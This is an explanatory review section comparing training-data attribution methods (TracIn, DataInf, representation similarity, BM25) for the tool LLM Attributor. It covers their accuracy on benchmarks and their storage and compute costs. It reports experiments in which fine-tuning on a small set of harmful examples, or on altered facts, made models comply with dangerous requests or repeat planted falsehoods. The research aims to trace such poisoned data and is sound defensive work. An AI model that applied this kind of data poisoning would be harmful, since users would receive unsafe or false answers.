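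Garima and colleagues' work gives some support to Lee and colleagues' use of checkpoints. In the ideal version of TracIn, two identical data points will almost certainly get different scores because training used them at different steps. The checkpoint version scores them equally, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. Garima and colleagues consider it an improvement that this version ignores the order of the data, which would differ in another run.

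The choice of checkpoints still affects the result, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some of them may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with some wrong labels and compared TracIn's results at different checkpoints. TracIn picked out more of the mislabelled deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and emphasised trucks at a later one, probably because the model learned to recognise these classes at different times.

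LLM Attributor's median should be treated with caution because it can hide an effect that appears at only one checkpoint. If a data point scores 0 at four checkpoints and 5 at another, the sum is 5 but the median is 0. The 5 might be noise, in which case the median is right to exclude it, or it might reflect the stage of training when the data point had its effect.

TracIn avoids this problem but leaves out the Hessian. The dot product in Kwon and colleagues' tests is essentially TracIn at a single checkpoint, so those tests don't compare DataInf with TracIn over several checkpoints. Lee and colleagues don't compare the two methods either, so users have little evidence for choosing between them.

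## How accurate are such scores, and how far do they scale?

The available tests cover DataInf and related methods, but not the median score across checkpoints that LLM Attributor reports, so they are only indirect evidence about the tool.

### Finding harmful training examples

Li and colleagues tested DataInf on a problem much like Megan's. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a smaller version of the model in LLM Attributor's demonstrations, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. Each harmful example paired a dangerous request with an answer that complied. The resulting model complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, while a model trained only on harmless examples complied with fewer than 1%, so the harmful examples as a group caused the behaviour.

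For each new harmful request and response, Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones. DataInf's top choice was harmful 7.3% of the time, about as often as a random choice would be, since 8% of the examples were harmful. In one case, it traced instructions for insider trading to advice on recycling paper. When half the training examples were harmful, its top choice had been harmful 92.5% of the time.

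The gradient dot product scored only 0.1%, far below chance, perhaps because a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for nearly every response. Representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the response, scored 97.7%. It was less accurate further down the list, with harmful examples making up about half of its top 20 on Llama2-7b and only 16% on another model, Mistral-7b. A developer who deleted those 20 examples would have left many of the harmful ones in place.

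Li and colleagues also repeated two of DataInf's original tests. DataInf's top-ranked example was of the right type 99% of the time on the templated maths problems and 39% of the time on sentence transformations, such as removing all the vowels. Kwon and colleagues had reported that, for a typical sentence in the transformation test, 99.7% of the examples at the top of DataInf's ranking were of the right type. Li and colleagues got 24% on the same measure.

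That is a large gap for one method on one dataset. The model sizes differed, and the rankings may have too. Li and colleagues treat examples with larger absolute scores as more influential. If they ranked examples that way, their top results would have mixed examples that worked strongly against a response with those that supported it. LLM Attributor lists the two groups separately, so its users might see better results.

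### Is the Hessian to blame?

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results: damping cancels out the Hessian, fine-tuning may not have converged, and parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour.

The argument about damping starts from the inverse that influence functions need, which they expand as a series:

*(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × [I − H/λ + (H/λ)² − …]*

If the later terms are negligible, the inverse is the identity matrix divided by λ. Multiplying by it rescales every score equally, so the Hessian doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the gradient dot product. Li and colleagues argue that this is nearly true of models fine-tuned with LoRA because their Hessians have low rank, meaning that the loss curves in relatively few directions.

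The later terms are small only if λ is much larger than the curvature in every direction that matters, which low rank doesn't guarantee. Where the curvature is 800 times λ, the correct multiplier is 1/(801λ), and the series doesn't converge. The flat directions don't help either, because DataInf builds its substitute for the Hessian from the training gradients, so every training gradient lies entirely within the directions that have curvature.

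DataInf's damping rule sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature across all D parameters in a layer. Because n data points can produce curvature in at most n directions, the average curvature in those directions is at least 10D/n times λ. In the test with 250 examples, each LoRA matrix had 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 entries. If each matrix is treated as a layer, that average is at least 655 times λ, so the exact damped inverse would be far from a multiple of the identity.

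DataInf's shortcut can still make its scores close to the dot product when the gradients have little in common. The problem is then the shortcut, and a more accurate inverse might give better rankings.

The results don't fit the explanation very well. On sentence transformations, DataInf scored 39% and the dot product 14% with Llama2-7b, but 32% and 54% with Mistral-7b. LiSSA, an older algorithm that approaches the inverse in repeated steps, did match the dot product almost exactly. Kwon and colleagues had seen LiSSA reduce to the dot product in their own tests and suspected numerical instability was the cause.

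Li and colleagues' evidence on convergence is more directly relevant to LLM Attributor. They measured accuracy at successive checkpoints and found that DataInf and the dot product stayed poor and unstable, while representation similarity worked consistently. Taking the median across checkpoints doesn't correct scores that are wrong at most of them.

Their remaining explanation is based on how far fine-tuning moved the parameters. Harmless and harmful examples both moved them by about 0.13, but only the harmful ones made the model unsafe, so distance is a poor guide to behaviour. However, an influence function also depends on direction, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on the same passage.

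### Tracing false facts

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for DataInf, at least for facts, in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They fine-tuned models on 5,473 short factual statements after altering some of the answers. For instance, they replaced "Italy" with "Canada" in a set of statements, including one about a cheese's origin. The model then said that an Italian businessman had died in Canada, and each method had to find the altered statements behind the error.

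On Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, DataInf placed 47.5% of the relevant statements in its top 50. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, placed 23.6%. BM25 was at a disadvantage because a search for "Canada" also finds true statements about Canada.

The order reversed on FTRACE, an older benchmark whose supporting statements share more of their wording with the question. BM25 found 85.8% and DataInf found 4.9%. The wildfire example has a similar overlap in wording, so a text search would probably have worked there too.

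Jiao and colleagues also ran the most important experiment, in which they removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer and retrained the model. They used questions that the original model had consistently answered with the planted falsehood. Llama-3.2-1B still gave the false answer 19.4% of the time when the removed examples were ranked by DataInf, compared with 22.2% for BM25 and 28.3% for representation similarity. These differences are small, and without a figure for removing random examples, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rankings.

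The cosine similarity of the gradients gave the best result, 10.2%. This is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so a data point doesn't score higher just because its gradient is large. LLM Attributor already stores the gradients, so this method would be easy to add.

DataInf found 47.5% of the altered statements, barely more than the plain dot product's 46.5%. The damping may explain why the gain was so small. Jiao and colleagues set it to 0.00001 for every layer, which lost the balance between layers that the original rule provides. This fixed value could also exceed the curvature in some layers, and the argument about a near-identity inverse would then apply to them.

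### Lookalikes and the model's own words

Another test in the benchmark hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues measured each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which here is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. DataInf averaged 0.552 on Llama-3.2-1B, but its score fell to 0.304 when they added similar but safe examples, such as polite refusals of harmful requests.

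Most of that fall came from one of the three sets of unsafe examples, where DataInf dropped from a perfect score to 0.369. Its scores had apparently depended on the form of the requests, which the refusals shared. Articles that debunk the conspiracy theory could cause the same problem in the wildfire example. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A classifier may be the better tool for a developer who already knows what kind of bad example to look for.

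A smaller experiment in the appendix raises a greater concern about LLM Attributor. In the main tests, Jiao and colleagues traced example responses taken from the unsafe datasets. When they instead traced unsafe responses that the model had generated, every gradient method they tried did much worse. On Pythia-1b, another small model, DataInf's score on one set fell from 0.999 to 0.004, which is no better than chance. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of generated text.

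LLM Attributor is designed to trace a model's own text. The experiment covered only one small model. It also scored whole responses, so selecting a short phrase, as Louis did, might avoid some of the noise, though nobody has shown this.

### When the evidence is a few words long

A long training document may contain only a few words that matter to an output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CATT to study this problem. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a recent 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so the answers could have come only from the fine-tuning data. In one task, each fact was a made-up function that always returned the same made-up value. Each function was covered in 1 to 50 documents, ranging from tutorials to cheat sheets.

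Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N. Recall for EK-FAC, a more elaborate approximation to the influence function than DataInf, fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50. The number of documents per fact may not be the only reason for the decline, because the amount of training was roughly fixed. The model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50.

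Adding distractors, one-line statements about other functions in the same format as the test question, cut EK-FAC's average recall from 0.59 to 0.06. TracIn, the alternative method in LLM Attributor, averaged only 0.21 without distractors, with no clear decline as the number of documents grew. With distractors, its average fell to 0.05.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the fact. The ordinary loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, which can include the very words that state the fact. They compare it with another loss, the negative log-odds. If p is the probability of the correct token, then:

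*ordinary loss = −log p*

*negative log-odds = −log [p / (1 − p)]*

*gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds*

The ordinary gradient is half the log-odds gradient when p is 0.5, but only 1% of it when p is 0.99. So the better the model has learned a fact, the harder it is to trace that fact to its training data using the ordinary loss. This shrinkage may also help explain the trouble with generated text, because a model tends to produce words to which it assigns high probability.

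To fix this, they compute gradients with the negative log-odds and score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 0.30, changing only the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points. Results improved less on a harder task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, and no gradient method averaged above 0.55 on it.

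The new loss also helped on FTRACE, where Yu and colleagues removed top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With both changes, removing the documents chosen by the dot product reduced the model's accuracy by 23%, up from 7%. The gains are therefore unlikely to be limited to invented functions.

Yu and colleagues did not test DataInf, but it starts from the same kind of gradient and probably has the same weakness. LLM Attributor scores whole data points, so a long article with one relevant sentence could rank below a short text with none. Yu and colleagues found that averaging over tokens favoured the distractors, which were about 12 tokens long, over the real documents, which averaged around 240 or more. If LLM Attributor averages in the same way, a post on X will have an advantage over a news article regardless of their content.

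### Would a simpler method do better?

The three studies give conflicting results for the two obvious alternatives, representation similarity and BM25. Every measure in this table runs from 0 to 1, but the studies use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | DataInf | Gradient dot product | Representation similarity | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 8% of data (Li and colleagues) | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.977 | not tested |
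| Altered facts (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.475 | 0.465 | 0.552 | 0.236 |
| FTRACE facts (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.450 | 0.858 |
| Unsafe data with safe lookalikes (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.304 | 0.302 | 0.597 | not tested |
| Invented functions (Yu and colleagues) | not tested | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Invented functions with distractors (Yu and colleagues) | not tested | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

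The design of the tests probably explains most of the disagreement. All three studies computed representation similarity from the model's activations at the last token of each text. This works well when a whole training example resembles the output, as one set of harmful instructions resembles another, but badly when the relevant fact is in the middle of a cheat sheet, and even worse when a distractor copies the format of the question. BM25 does well on the invented functions because their names are rare tokens.

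Text search can also miss the correct source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models about them, often in disguised or indirect ways. The strongest of eleven retrieval methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average, while the ranker they trained reached 52.2%. They did not test influence methods, which they regard as addressing a separate, causal question.

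A developer could reasonably start with a text search, which takes seconds, and turn to LLM Attributor if the search finds nothing convincing. Agreement between the two methods on a data point offers some reassurance, though shared wording can mislead both.

### Storage and time

Lee and colleagues don't report their LoRA settings, the number of checkpoints or the size of the dataset, so any estimate of the disk space needed for the stored gradients depends on assumptions. The wildfire dataset includes a data point numbered 1388, which suggests a total of perhaps 1,500 points.

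The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 has 40 layers with a width of 5,120. Suppose the developer applies LoRA at rank 8 to two weight matrices in each layer:

- Each weight matrix gets 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920 trainable parameters.
- Two matrices in each of 40 layers make about 6.55 million parameters.
- At two bytes per number, one gradient takes about 13 MB.
- For 1,500 data points and three checkpoints, the gradients take about 59 GB.

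That fits on an ordinary laptop drive, but the total grows in proportion to the dataset. A million data points would need about 39 terabytes. Without LoRA, a gradient for all 13 billion parameters would take 26 gigabytes, and the 1,500 data points would need 117 terabytes.

Newer methods compress the gradients first. One that Yu and colleagues tested reduces 129.9 million numbers to 126,976, about a thousandth as many. With the compressed gradients, TracIn's average recall on the invented functions fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

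Computing the gradients also takes time. Yu and colleagues needed about 28 hours on one A100 (a data-centre graphics processor) to run TracIn and a close variant on 5,000 documents and 200 questions, using eight checkpoints and both losses. Representation similarity took about seven minutes and BM25 a few seconds.

Jiao and colleagues left DataInf out of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, saying that it did not scale to that size in their setup. In their appendix, they explain that they left out EK-FAC because it needed too much memory and computation. For DataInf, they note only that earlier experiments on larger models used very small datasets and easy tasks, which doesn't show that it can't run at 8 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues had already run it at 13 billion, on 900 training examples at a time.

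Computing time is the more likely obstacle. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, DataInf took ten hours to score the roughly 10,000 conversations, while the dot product took an hour and a quarter. The dot product took eight hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, so DataInf would take about 64 hours if the ratio stayed the same. A developer could wait that long for an important investigation, but probably not after every change to the dataset.

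A model's original training data is far beyond this range. If the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches came in documents of 2,000 tokens each, storing a full gradient of a 13-billion-parameter model for every document would take about 60 exabytes, or 60 million terabytes. OLMoTrace and ELIA don't need to store gradients because they look for matching or similar text instead of estimating influence.
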